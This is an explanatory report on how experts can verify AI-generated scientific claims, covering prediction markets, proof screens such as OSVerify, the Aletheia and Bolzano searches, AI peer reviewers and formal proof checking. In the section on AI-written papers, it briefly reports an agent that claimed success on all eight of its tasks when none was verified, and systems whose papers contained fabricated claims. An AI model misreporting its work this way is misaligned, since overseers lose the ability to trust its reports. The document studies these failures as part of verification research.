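All of these methods need an estimate of how likely a claim is to be wrong. *The Verification Bottleneck: Managing Trust in Post-AGI Science*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, proposes combining three sources for this estimate, an approach it calls epistemic triage. Prediction markets would collect people's opinions about a claim, statistical thresholds would screen it by the strength of its evidence, and anomaly detection would flag results that look unusual. Claims would then move through increasingly thorough checks, each labeled with the stage it had reached.

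Researchers have tested the three parts separately, with mixed results. Conformal selection is a statistical threshold, and eBird's flags for unusual sightings are a form of anomaly detection. Both save experts' time but miss some cases.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a claim is true. If a contract that pays $1 sells for 70 cents, the traders collectively think the claim is about 70% likely to be true. I2SC's *Prediction Markets for Science* (2026) describes a 2015 test by Anna Dreber and colleagues, who set up markets on whether psychology studies would replicate. The markets predicted the results correctly 71% of the time, compared with 58% for a survey of the same people.

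Markets in which software agents do the trading would take much less expert time, but the evidence for them is weaker. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) compared markets of people, of software agents and of both. According to a review on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, the software-only market predicted that all 30 test claims would replicate, with prices between about 0.62 and 0.76, so it gives little help in deciding which claims to check. Mixed markets had the smallest average error in sociology (0.42) and political science (0.39), and human-only markets had the smallest in psychology (0.38). Pricing every claim at 0.50 would give an average error of 0.50, so even the best of these markets were only modestly informative.

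In *Can LLM Prediction Markets Separate Novel Research from Noise?*, Takagi ran a small test on claims from an AI research agent. Five copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, given different instructions such as to act as a sceptic or an optimist, each estimated the chance that a claim was right, and the "market price" was the average of their estimates. Over 17 claims, the average had a Brier score of 0.177, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. But nearly three-quarters of the claims counted as verified, so giving every claim that same probability would have scored about 0.2. The best of the five copies, which scored 0.145, was told to start from a base rate of 60% and adjust it for the evidence. For some claims, the "correct" answer was the research agent's own confidence, so the test is partly circular.

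*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests much larger markets, in which AI agents could trade on millions of untested hypotheses and direct resources to the most promising, if the markets can be made reliable and hard to manipulate. In Ahart's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026), a researcher named Borghesi is more cautious and would use market prices as one signal among many, because they may reflect short-term sentiment or the wording of a contract.

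A market also needs someone to find out which traders were right. If a laboratory checks only the claims that traders doubt, bets on the other claims never pay out, and traders have little reason to think carefully about them. Checking a few claims at random would help, but that takes expert hours, as does trading if the traders are the same specialists whose time is already short. A price reflects only the chance that a claim is wrong, so the laboratory still has to judge how much harm the error would do and how many other results depend on the claim.

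## How can rare valid discoveries be found without reading every candidate?

When few candidates are valid, an automatic screen can save experts from reading many of the invalid ones, but it usually discards some valid ones too. A team choosing a screen has to decide how many valid results it is willing to lose.

### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose an AI system writes 2,000 proofs, of which 100 are valid, a base rate of 5%. A screen that rejects every proof classifies 1,900 of them correctly, so it is 95% accurate but finds no valid proofs. Another screen keeps 95 of the valid proofs and rejects 58% of the invalid ones. Its accuracy is only about 60%, but it cuts the experts' reading from 2,000 proofs to 893 and loses five valid results.

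In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) propose a better way to choose a screen than by accuracy. A team first sets a limit on the false-rejection rate, such as 5%, and then picks the screen with the highest invalid-rejection rate within that limit. The idea comes from a 1933 paper on statistical tests by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, which limits the rate of one kind of error and then minimizes the other.

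One-sided verification caps the share of valid candidates lost, but experts still have to read many invalid ones. Conformal selection instead caps the share of invalid candidates among those it picks, but a strict cap can exclude most of the valid ones.

### What each valid result costs

In the example, 95 valid proofs and 798 invalid ones reach the experts. They read 893 proofs to find 95 valid results, or 9.4 for each. In general:

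reviews per valid result found = 1 + (share invalid × (1 − invalid-rejection rate)) ÷ (share valid × (1 − false-rejection rate))

If 5% of candidates are valid and the screen wrongly rejects 5% of those, experts review an average of 1 + 20 × (1 − invalid-rejection rate) candidates for each valid one that passes the screen. The 1 is the valid candidate itself, and the second term is the number of invalid candidates that also pass. The 20 comes from 0.95 ÷ (0.05 × 0.95).

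Nie and colleagues found that a conventional screen rejected 35.9% of invalid research-level proofs, while their own rejected 58.0%. If 5% of candidates were valid, their screen would reduce the number of reviews needed per valid result from about 13.8 to 9.4. At three hours per review, that would save about 13 hours per valid result.

| Base rate | No screen | Screen rejects 35.9% of invalid candidates | Screen rejects 58.0% |
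|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 reviews | 67.8 | 44.8 |
| 5% | 20 | 13.8 | 9.4 |
| 20% | 5 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

A better screen saves the most work when valid results are rarest. If 20% of candidates are valid, the same improvement saves less than one review per valid result.

The formula counts only the experts' work, so a team could get a very low figure by discarding too many candidates. A screen that rejected 98% of invalid proofs and half of the valid ones would need fewer than two reviews per valid result found, but it would lose 50 of the 100 discoveries. The team therefore has to set the limit on false rejections first.

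The formula also treats all reviews as equally long. An expert can stop reading an invalid proof at the first fatal error but has to read a valid one to the end. But the invalid proofs that pass a good screen probably contain subtler errors than the ones it removed, and those errors take longer to find.

### How OSVerify looks for errors

A common way to screen proofs is to have a language model judge the whole proof several times and reject it if enough votes are negative. Extra votes soon stop helping. On the research-level proofs, this method rejected 35.6% of the invalid proofs with 16 votes and the same share with 64.

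OSVerify, the screen that Nie and colleagues built, relies on the idea that it is easier to check one suspected error than to find an error somewhere in a long argument. It works in four steps:

1. **Split.** A language model divides the solution into two consecutive parts and then divides each part again, unless a part is already as small as it can usefully be. With the standard settings, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces: the whole solution, two large parts and four smaller ones.
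2. **Propose errors.** The model looks for possible errors in each piece, with the whole problem and solution still in view. For each one, it identifies the doubtful step and explains why it might sink the proof.
3. **Validate each error.** The model examines every proposed error separately, 16 times. Each time, it decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or substantial.
4. **Decide.** The solution's score is the highest number of "substantial" votes that any single error received. If the score reaches a cut-off, OSVerify rejects the solution.

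Suppose the cut-off is 15 votes and a proof has three proposed errors, with 2, 5 and 15 "substantial" votes. OSVerify rejects the proof because the third error reaches the cut-off. If the votes had been 2, 5 and 9, the proof would pass despite having three proposed errors.

A single fatal gap invalidates a proof, so one confirmed error is enough to reject it, but a single unconfirmed objection isn't. Nie and colleagues also tried rejecting a proof whenever any of 16 verdicts on the whole proof was negative. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this rule rejected so many valid solutions that it almost never met the 5% limit.

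A test of the underlying idea compared how well gpt-oss-120b judged whole solutions and individual errors. The model ranked an invalid solution as more doubtful than a valid one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 90% for telling substantial errors from harmless ones. However, a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which errors were substantial, so the 90% measures agreement with another AI system, not with mathematicians.

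### How well it worked

Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on three sets of solutions. Putnam100 contains solutions to problems from a university mathematics competition, and Hard2Verify contains AI-written solutions that experts graded step by step. FirstProof-Eval contains human and AI solutions to 20 research problems from First Proof, the challenge that Aletheia entered. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected while keeping at least 95% of the valid ones.

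| Test set | Valid / invalid solutions | 16 votes on the whole solution | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 50 / 58 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 37 / 163 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 35 / 59 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Averaged over the three sets, OSVerify would leave experts with 46% fewer invalid solutions to read than voting would. Training the validator on 1,687 examples of substantial and harmless errors raised the reduction to 57%. Most of that gain came from Putnam100, and the training examples included other Putnam problems. On the research-level proofs, training raised it from 34% to 41%.

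Nie and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b for all these results because it is fairly weak, and they wanted to simulate cases where a discovery is too hard for the verifier to make itself. GPT-5 mini, another modest model, improved similarly on FirstProof-Eval, from 42.6% to 60.0%.

The percentages are probably too high, because the researchers chose each cut-off on the same solutions they used to measure the results. The samples are also small. With 35 valid research-level solutions, the 5% limit allows only one false rejection, and one in 35 is compatible with a true false-rejection rate of up to about 13%. On Putnam100, differences in style may also have made valid solutions easier to distinguish from invalid ones, since the valid solutions are official and the invalid ones all come from AI models.

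In a smaller test, Nie and colleagues avoided the problem with the cut-off by setting it on 100 valid solutions to other Putnam problems before applying it to Putnam100. OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones. The only cut-off safe enough for voting let every solution through. This suggests that OSVerify's advantage is real, at least for competition problems. But a team working on research problems would rarely have 100 proofs it already knew to be valid for setting the cut-off.

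A stricter limit on losing valid candidates can also make a screen useless. If Nie and colleagues allowed no valid Putnam100 solution to be lost, OSVerify could reject none of the invalid ones without training, but 86% of them with the trained validator.

### When a flawed proof has a correct conclusion

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify, this time with leading commercial models, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in an area of mathematics. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. All the papers' main conclusions still held after revision.

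A team that discarded every proof with a confirmed mistake would have lost 11 correct discoveries. For work like this, it is more useful to treat a rejection as a request for repairs than as a final verdict. In mathematics, the team can often send the proof back to the AI system that wrote it, so repairs need not take much expert time. OSVerify has already been used this way in an automated problem-solving system, where it rejected failed attempts until the system proved three open statements in the Langlands program, a network of conjectures linking number theory to other fields. Experts later confirmed the proofs.

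The test on the 11 preprints doesn't show how many false alarms experts had to dismiss. False alarms were a severe problem for earlier models. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested several of them on 83 published papers with known serious errors. The best, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only about one in 16 of the problems it reported was a known error.

### Thousands of open problems

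In a real search, nobody knows in advance which candidates are valid. *Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest such searches in mathematics, covering about 3,800 open problems that AI agents had extracted from research papers. The search used an open-source system, also called Bolzano, in which one language model attempts a problem, another criticises the attempt and updates shared notes, and the cycle repeats.

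Another language model then screened the outputs for real progress. It compared promising claims with the question in the original paper, because a correct proof of a misquoted problem may not answer that question. People assessed only the outputs it flagged.

| Source of the problems | Problems | Flagged as promising | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent preprints | 1,600 | 250 | about 90 |
| STOC 2026 papers | 420 | 41 | 4 confirmed |
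| Earlier papers from STOC and similar conferences | 900 | 57 | about 40 |
| A combinatorics workshop | 880 | 137 | about 80 |
| Total | 3,800 | 485 | about 214 |

On these figures, people assessed a little over two flagged outputs for each solution. But apart from the STOC row, the solved counts are estimates that rest partly on a language model's judgement. Feedback from the researchers behind many of the original papers suggests that these estimates are reasonable.

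The four results from papers at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have the strongest support. The people who wrote those papers confirmed all four, although they reviewed only the main idea for two. In one result, Bolzano constructed an optimisation problem that has a solution but none in rational numbers. Four is a minimum, because the researchers chose those results for careful checking and did not report a count for the other 37.

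Feng, Trinh and colleagues describe more fully the answers that passed their screening in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). In December 2025 they ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. They had too few experts to read 700 answers, so Aletheia's own verifier screened them first.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
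| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's verifier passed | 212 |
| Answers left after a quick check by mathematicians | 27 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions | 5 |

The mathematicians could clearly grade 200 of the 212 answers. They found fundamental flaws in 137 and judged 63 technically correct. Fifty of those 63 were worthless, because they answered a version of the problem that Erdős almost certainly didn't mean. Some problem statements contained copying errors, but more often Aletheia had used the wrong meaning of a technical term because nobody had given it the website's definitions.

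The team therefore had to work through about 16 answers for each meaningful one and 42 for each new one. The slowest part was checking whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. During this work, the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five. A formal proof checker would not have helped, because a verified proof can still prove the wrong statement or a known result (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *From Solvers to Research*).

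The new solutions were also modest. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the five would justify a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of a graduate exercise. Many of the problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them.

Bolzano's estimated success rate among flagged outputs is 44%, far higher than Aletheia's 6.5%. Newer models and the comparison with the original papers probably explain some of the difference. Bolzano's successes may also have been counted more loosely, since mathematicians graded every answer that Aletheia's verifier passed.

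### Ranking drug candidates

In biology, a screen usually can't reject a hypothesis by finding a fatal error, so systems tend to rank hypotheses instead. Co-Scientist, described in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), ranks them with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Each new hypothesis starts with 1,200 points. A language model compares two hypotheses at a time on novelty, correctness and testability, and the winner's rating rises while the loser's falls. On the usual chess scale, a hypothesis rated 200 points above another should win about three comparisons out of four.

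An Elo rating shows only how a hypothesis compares with the others in the tournament, so one hypothesis will rank first even if all of them are wrong. The ratings therefore help an expert decide what to read first, but not whether anything on the list is worth testing.

In a search for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, oncologists reviewed the 30 top-ranked candidates and chose five for laboratory tests. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells. Some of these already had supporting evidence, so the researchers also asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease. Experts chose three, and one, KIRA6, was active.

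The drug KIRA6 shows how much a "success" can depend on which cells are tested. In one leukaemia cell line, it worked at about one-eighteenth of the concentration needed to affect the non-cancerous comparison cells. In two of the other three lines, it needed a concentration several times higher than in the comparison cells, whereas a useful treatment should affect cancer cells at lower concentrations.

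Experts took about three hours to choose candidates for the leukaemia tests. The ranking probably saved them a good deal of reading, but the laboratory results also reflect their judgement, because they chose drugs based on how each was likely to affect the disease rather than taking the top five.

Other evidence on Co-Scientist's judgement is mixed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its reviewing agent distinguished right answers from wrong ones only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That test used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now several generations old. In a blind comparison of four AI systems on 11 research goals, experts ranked Co-Scientist best on average, but its average rank of 2.36 was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected by chance.

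### Which statements in a report need checking

Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, does more of the selection itself. It spends up to 12 hours analysing a dataset and reading papers, then reports the discoveries it selects as most important. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of these reports. The scientists had to reproduce each result or find support for it without seeing the code or papers Kosmos relied on. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

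| Type of statement | Checked | Accurate | Number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 85.5% | 8 |
| Findings from the literature | 28 | 82.1% | 5 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 19 | 57.9% | 8 |
| All | 102 | 79.4% | 21 |

The type of statement is a simple guide to where the errors are. A reviewer with time for 19 statements would find 8 errors by checking all 19 interpretations, compared with about 4 by choosing statements at random. Because the sample is small, the true accuracy of interpretations could plausibly be anywhere from a third to four-fifths.

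Errors in interpretation can do the most damage because interpretations explain what a report's results mean. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos often mistakes statistically significant results for scientifically important ones. An average Kosmos report contains 75 to 100 claims, and the researchers know of no reliable automatic way to tell which are accurate, new and significant, so finding the valuable ones still takes a lot of specialists' time.

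### What is known about the discarded candidates

Nie and colleagues already knew the answers, so they could count the valid solutions that OSVerify rejected. In the other studies, the number of discoveries lost is unknown.

Nobody systematically reviewed the 3,315 Bolzano outputs that the screen did not flag, and Zámečník and colleagues acknowledge that some may be useful. If 1% of them contained a solution, the screen would have missed about 33 solutions, or about 13% of all those Bolzano found. If 5% did, it would have missed about 166, or 44%. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged outputs could narrow this range.

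The Erdős study could have lost valid answers at two points. Aletheia's verifier rejected 488 answers that the mathematicians did not grade. Human reviewers then cut the list from 212 to 27. Most of them were not specialists in the relevant area, and they put speed first, which may have made them less accurate.

By the time the study appeared, other AI systems had produced solutions to six Erdős problems that are not among Aletheia's 13. This suggests the study missed some solutions that AI could already produce, but it doesn't show whether Aletheia failed to find them or found them and then rejected them.

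In the leukaemia experiments, experts chose drugs for testing from the top of Co-Scientist's list, so the results can't show whether lower-ranked drugs would have done as well. Co-Scientist's tournament may also make early mistakes hard to correct. Low-ranked hypotheses get fewer matches, each decided by a single quick comparison instead of the longer debates given to high-ranked ones, so a good idea that loses its first few matches has fewer chances to recover.

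Testing some low-ranked drugs would help show whether the ranking works, but a handful would be too few to settle it. If five top-ranked and five low-ranked drugs were tested and three of the ten worked, luck alone would put all three in the top group about 8% of the time.

The Kosmos audit covered only statements in its reports. It could not show whether Kosmos had chosen the most promising analyses or passed over a better lead. Mitchener and colleagues note that separate runs may not reach the same discoveries, so a second run on the same data could find what the first missed.

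## How much expert work can AI reviewers and proof checkers take over?

Reviewing a claim involves finding its faults, judging which of them matter, and certifying that what remains is sound. AI systems can now do much of the fault-finding and some of the judging, but little of the certifying outside formal mathematics. Suppose a paper says that a drug shrinks tumours in mice, and a reviewer notices that the abstract mentions 24 mice but the results table lists 22. She has found a fault. To judge whether the two missing mice matter, she needs to know how such experiments usually go. To certify the result, she must be confident that no serious fault remains, including any that left no trace in the text.

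### Finding faults

Researchers often test AI reviewers by planting errors in real papers and counting how many the reviewers report. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet et al., 2026) used 357 planted errors, ranging from a flipped sign in an equation to a citation that reversed the cited paper's conclusion. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao et al., 2026) covered eight subject areas, from econometrics to genomics. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used ten psychology papers.

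| Test | Best single system | Errors it caught | All systems or models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | Skepthical (several models) | 70.6% | not reported |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | not reported |
| Nguyen and colleagues | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 83.3% |
| Litvak | GPT-5.5 | 71% | 93% |

How many errors an AI reviewer finds depends heavily on the set-up. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, found 29% with the same request and 61% with detailed instructions, which led it to write scripts that checked the numbers. A laboratory therefore needs to test the exact system it plans to use. GPT-5.5 is no longer the newest model,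 so current systems may do better.

Errors are harder to catch when the evidence lies outside the paper. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, always retrieves the cited papers. It caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system caught more than 27%. Claude Code could have retrieved the papers but never did.

Missing information is also hard for AI reviewers to detect. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were deletions. In one case, Litvak removed a paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that some might have been left out.

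False alarms from an AI reviewer also take up expert time. On unaltered papers, most systems had fewer than 10% of their objections judged clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% judged false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Skepthical's own mathematics module made those last two judgments, so both figures depend on its accuracy. After Nguyen and colleagues released OpenAIReview to the public, users gave its comments 1.44 likes for every dislike and complained mostly about false alarms and trivial points.

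Human reviewers also miss many flaws. In *PRISM* (2026), one AI system found 64% of the critical flaws in a set of papers, compared with 31% for the human baseline.

### Following the argument

A reviewer can spot a wrong number without understanding the paper's reasoning. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested whether automated reviewers notice when a conclusion no longer follows from the results. They took 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing and had GPT-4o-mini make 391 unsound copies. Some turned a correlation into a cause, and others weakened a result but kept the conclusion based on it. Another 540 copies had only harmless changes, such as British spelling.

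The unsound copies did not change any system's reviews significantly more than the harmless ones did, whether measured by the number of comments about soundness, the tone or the score. To check that the test could detect a difference, Dycke and Gurevych also simulated a reviewer that mentioned each flaw and lowered its score, and the test detected the difference in its reviews.

The models included GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4, all much less capable than current ones. Later results are better but uneven. On 115 papers from the same dataset, three systems built on Qwen3.5 mentioned the planted flaw in 15% to 21% of cases, and a specialised system did so in 27% (*ProReviewer* (2026)). Nguyen and colleagues tested detection of reasoning errors they had planted themselves. A model that read the whole paper at once detected 37% of them, while OpenAIReview, which reads passage by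 passage and keeps a running summary, detected 68%.

### Judging whether a fault matters

The best evidence in favour of AI reviewers comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from AI agents that could read each paper's code and supplementary files. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, how much it mattered and whether it was supported by enough evidence.

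| Reviewer | Correct | Importance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but its correct criticisms tended to matter more. The other two models' overall scores did not differ significantly from the best human's.

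These percentages cover only the criticisms each reviewer made, so they don't measure how many of a paper's problems the reviewer found. The AI agents could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged about nine. Kim and colleagues consider this cap a stricter test for the AI, but it may also have helped the AI by making it leave out minor points.

The scientists' most common complaint about the AI reviewers was ignorance of a field's customs. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing the details needed to reproduce its analysis, but the collaboration at CERN normally keeps those details internal. The scientists also often complained of excessive demands and of claims that something was missing when the paper contained it. An editor who accepted such criticisms without checking them could reject sound work.

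People often disagree about importance too. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60% of the time on how much it mattered. It is hard to show that a machine has learned to judge importance when there is often no agreed answer to compare its ratings with.

Each reviewer also finds only some of the problems. An AI reviewer raised about 27% of the criticisms that a human reviewer made, and a second human raised about 26%. When Kim and colleagues tested newer models, they counted only the best human criticisms and used an AI judge in place of the scientists. Claude Opus 4.7 raised 39% of those criticisms and GPT-5.4 raised 27%, although the judge approved 94% of the criticisms GPT-5.4 made. An AI review therefore mostly adds to a human review rather than duplicating it.

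### Why a clean report is not a certificate

Suppose an expert has 100 claims to review, 20 of them seriously wrong. An AI reviewer flags 70% of the wrong claims and 10% of the sound ones.

| | Wrong | Sound | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, so the expert reads them | 14 | 8 | 64% |
| Not flagged | 6 | 72 | 8% |

If the expert reads only the 22 flagged claims, she saves 78% of the work, but 8% of the claims she skips are wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for ideas that someone will test cheaply anyway, but not for a result that ten other projects will build on.

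AI-written papers are harder to review because they may report work that never happened. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) gave six automated research systems the questions behind eight prize-winning machine-learning papers. The systems produced 45 manuscripts, eight of them too short to review. Three AI reviewers (DeepReviewer, SafeReviewer and ZGCA) assessed the other 37, and the automated process accepted 10.

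Three people then reviewed each of the ten accepted papers, and they reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. This figure can't be a share of the ten papers, although the study's abstract can be read that way. The systems mostly used GPT-4o and o3-mini, so newer ones may fabricate less. The human reviewers knew that the papers were AI-generated, and nobody reran the experiments.

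AI judges can give very different verdicts. *RECLAIM* (2026) cites a case in which the share of AI-written papers rated comparable to the human originals varied from 14% to 82% depending on the judging model. Ding and colleagues also cite audits in which automated reviewers inflated the scores of papers written by language models.

Even a better AI judge would need the records of the work, because a well-written paper about an imaginary experiment can be perfectly consistent. Automated verifiers given logs of what the programs did caught nearly all planted execution failures, but they caught fewer mismatches between a paper and its code (*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026)). Ding and colleagues describe an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had verified results. The gap between claimed and verified success closed only when the system required proof of each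 result before the agent could report it.

### When two checkers share a blind spot

A second AI checker may catch errors that the first misses. Suppose each checker catches 80% of 1,000 errors. If their misses are unrelated, the second catches 80% of the 200 errors that the first missed, leaving 40.

Now suppose that 150 of the errors are of a kind neither checker ever notices, such as a false assumption in the textbooks both learned from. Each checker can still score 80% overall by catching 800 of the other 850.

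| Checkers | Errors left if misses are unrelated | Errors left with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One | 200 | 200 |
| Two | 40 | 153 |
| Three | 8 | 150 |

A laboratory that tested each checker separately would find that each catches 80% of errors in both situations. To tell the situations apart, it has to look at how the second checker does on the 200 errors that the first missed. The second should catch 160 of them if the misses are unrelated, but only 47 with the shared blind spot.

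A model is especially likely to miss errors when it checks its own work, because the assumption that produced an error can also make the error look right. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a test in which 14 open models missed 64.5% of their own errors, even though they caught the same errors when someone else presented them. Starting a new conversation doesn't fully fix this. On medical image questions, models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even when they couldn't see who had written them (*Verification Mirage*, 2026).

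Using different models helps. Litvak found no additional errors by running each of the main models three times, but pooling different systems raised the total from 71 to 93. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 caught 43% of them, while one by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 caught 57%. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Song also had to discard some records of doubtful origin.

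Models from different companies can still share errors. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In Kim and colleagues' study, two AI reviewers' criticisms of a paper matched about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 leading models from four providers also tended to propose similar hypotheses. Models that propose similar hypotheses may also accept the same bad ones.

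### What a proof checker settles

A formal proof checker need not miss the same errors as the generator, because it applies fixed logical rules instead of judging whether an argument looks right. Tools that screen proofs written in ordinary prose, such as Nie and colleagues' OSVerify, let some invalid proofs through, whereas Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms.

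Proof checkers can save experts a great deal of reading. Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes grew to more than 500 pages after he corrected problems in the first version. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, the proof passed formal verification by November 10, 2026. Nobody now has to read the whole proof to find out whether the argument holds.

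Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what Helfgott meant. Suppose a careless translator wrote that, for every odd number *n* above 5, there are primes *p*, *q* and *r* such that *n* − *p* − *q* − *r* = 0. In Lean, this is not equivalent to *n* = *p* + *q* + *r*, although it looks the same, because subtracting natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) gives 0 whenever the true answer would be negative. Any prime *p* larger than *n* would therefore satisfy the equation, whatever the other two primes were. Lean would correctly accept a very short proof of this statement, but the proof wouldn't show that *n* is a sum of three primes.

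A mathematician checks whether a formal statement matches the original by comparing the two, including every definition the formal statement depends on. She also checks the axioms, because a proof could assume the difficult part. She doesn't need to read the proof. Jiang and colleagues describe software that scores how well a formal statement matches its source. Such scores may reduce the work, but they don't establish that the two mean the same thing. People can also write the formal statement before the AI starts, as experts did for Google DeepMind's systems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

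The work of checking that formal statements match the original theorems varies greatly between projects. Fermat's Last Theorem fits in one line and uses only basic arithmetic, so people can check the statement quickly even though Anthropic's formal proof is about 13 million lines long. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to check because it lists several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions, each with its own definition. A textbook can contain hundreds of theorems, and a faithful translation of one is little evidence that the others are faithful.

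The record for 2026 is mixed but improving quickly. In May, Meta claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta Magazine reports that the result was full of errors. Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. Axiom Math, a startup, then formalised the classification and along the way found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers. Quanta Magazine cites the verdict of outside experts as evidence that the Anthropic and Axiom projects succeeded, but doesn't say how many statements those experts compared with the originals.

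These projects formalised known results, so nobody had to ask whether the theorems were worth proving. That question remains for new results, many of which also have no formal proof. Only about a third of the hundreds of results OpenAI announced in October came with formal proofs.

Software gives limited help in deciding whether a result is new. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes tests from 2026 in which automated novelty checks often reached the right verdict for weak reasons. They also missed earlier work that was scattered across several papers or absent from the usual indexes.

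### Verification-first peer review

Many AI review tools are designed to imitate a human reviewer's comments or predict the reviewer's score. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that this is the wrong goal, because human scores are often guesses made under time pressure. It recommends that AI run code, test calculations and produce evidence that other people can inspect. Cao and You are affiliated with CSPaper, which appears to make review tools, so they may have a commercial interest in the argument.

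Their model measures how closely a venue's scores follow the true quality of the work:

correlation = 1 ÷ √(1 + (1 − share checked)² × noise)

Noise is the variance of the errors in quick judgements divided by the variance in true quality. The table sets it at 4.

| Claims | Checks available | Share checked | Correlation by their formula | Correlation if each claim gets a full check or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
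| 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 25% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The last column differs because the formula treats every score as a blend of checking and guessing. If a venue instead checks some claims fully and only guesses at the rest, the formula has no square and the correlation is lower. Either way, scores become less reliable when the number of claims doubles, and recover if the number of checks doubles too. A tool that imitates quick human judgements does not change the share of claims that are checked.

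In the model, a check reveals the truth. This assumption is close to correct for a formal proof but much less so for a laboratory result. Bisht and colleagues point out that a proof checker can return a detailed error within seconds. For a proposed new material, a standard computer simulation takes hours and gives only a rough indication of whether the material is stable. Making the material can take months, and scientists still have to interpret the result.

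## How does a review policy become miscalibrated, and how can anyone tell?

A cut-off that was right when a laboratory chose it can become wrong later, even if nobody tries to game it. The model or the questions may change, or the experts' judgment may get worse. The laboratory can easily miss this, because the review policy determines which of the model's mistakes anyone sees.

### How a lucky start becomes permanent

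The laboratory receives selective feedback because it learns whether the model was right only when an expert reviews the output, not when the policy accepts it unread.

Suppose a laboratory will stop reviewing a model's high-confidence answers once it believes at least 80% of them are right. Only 70% are right, but the first five the laboratory reviews are all correct.

| Answers reviewed | Right | Observed accuracy | Cautious lower estimate |
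|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 55% |
| 10 | 8 | 80% | 49% |
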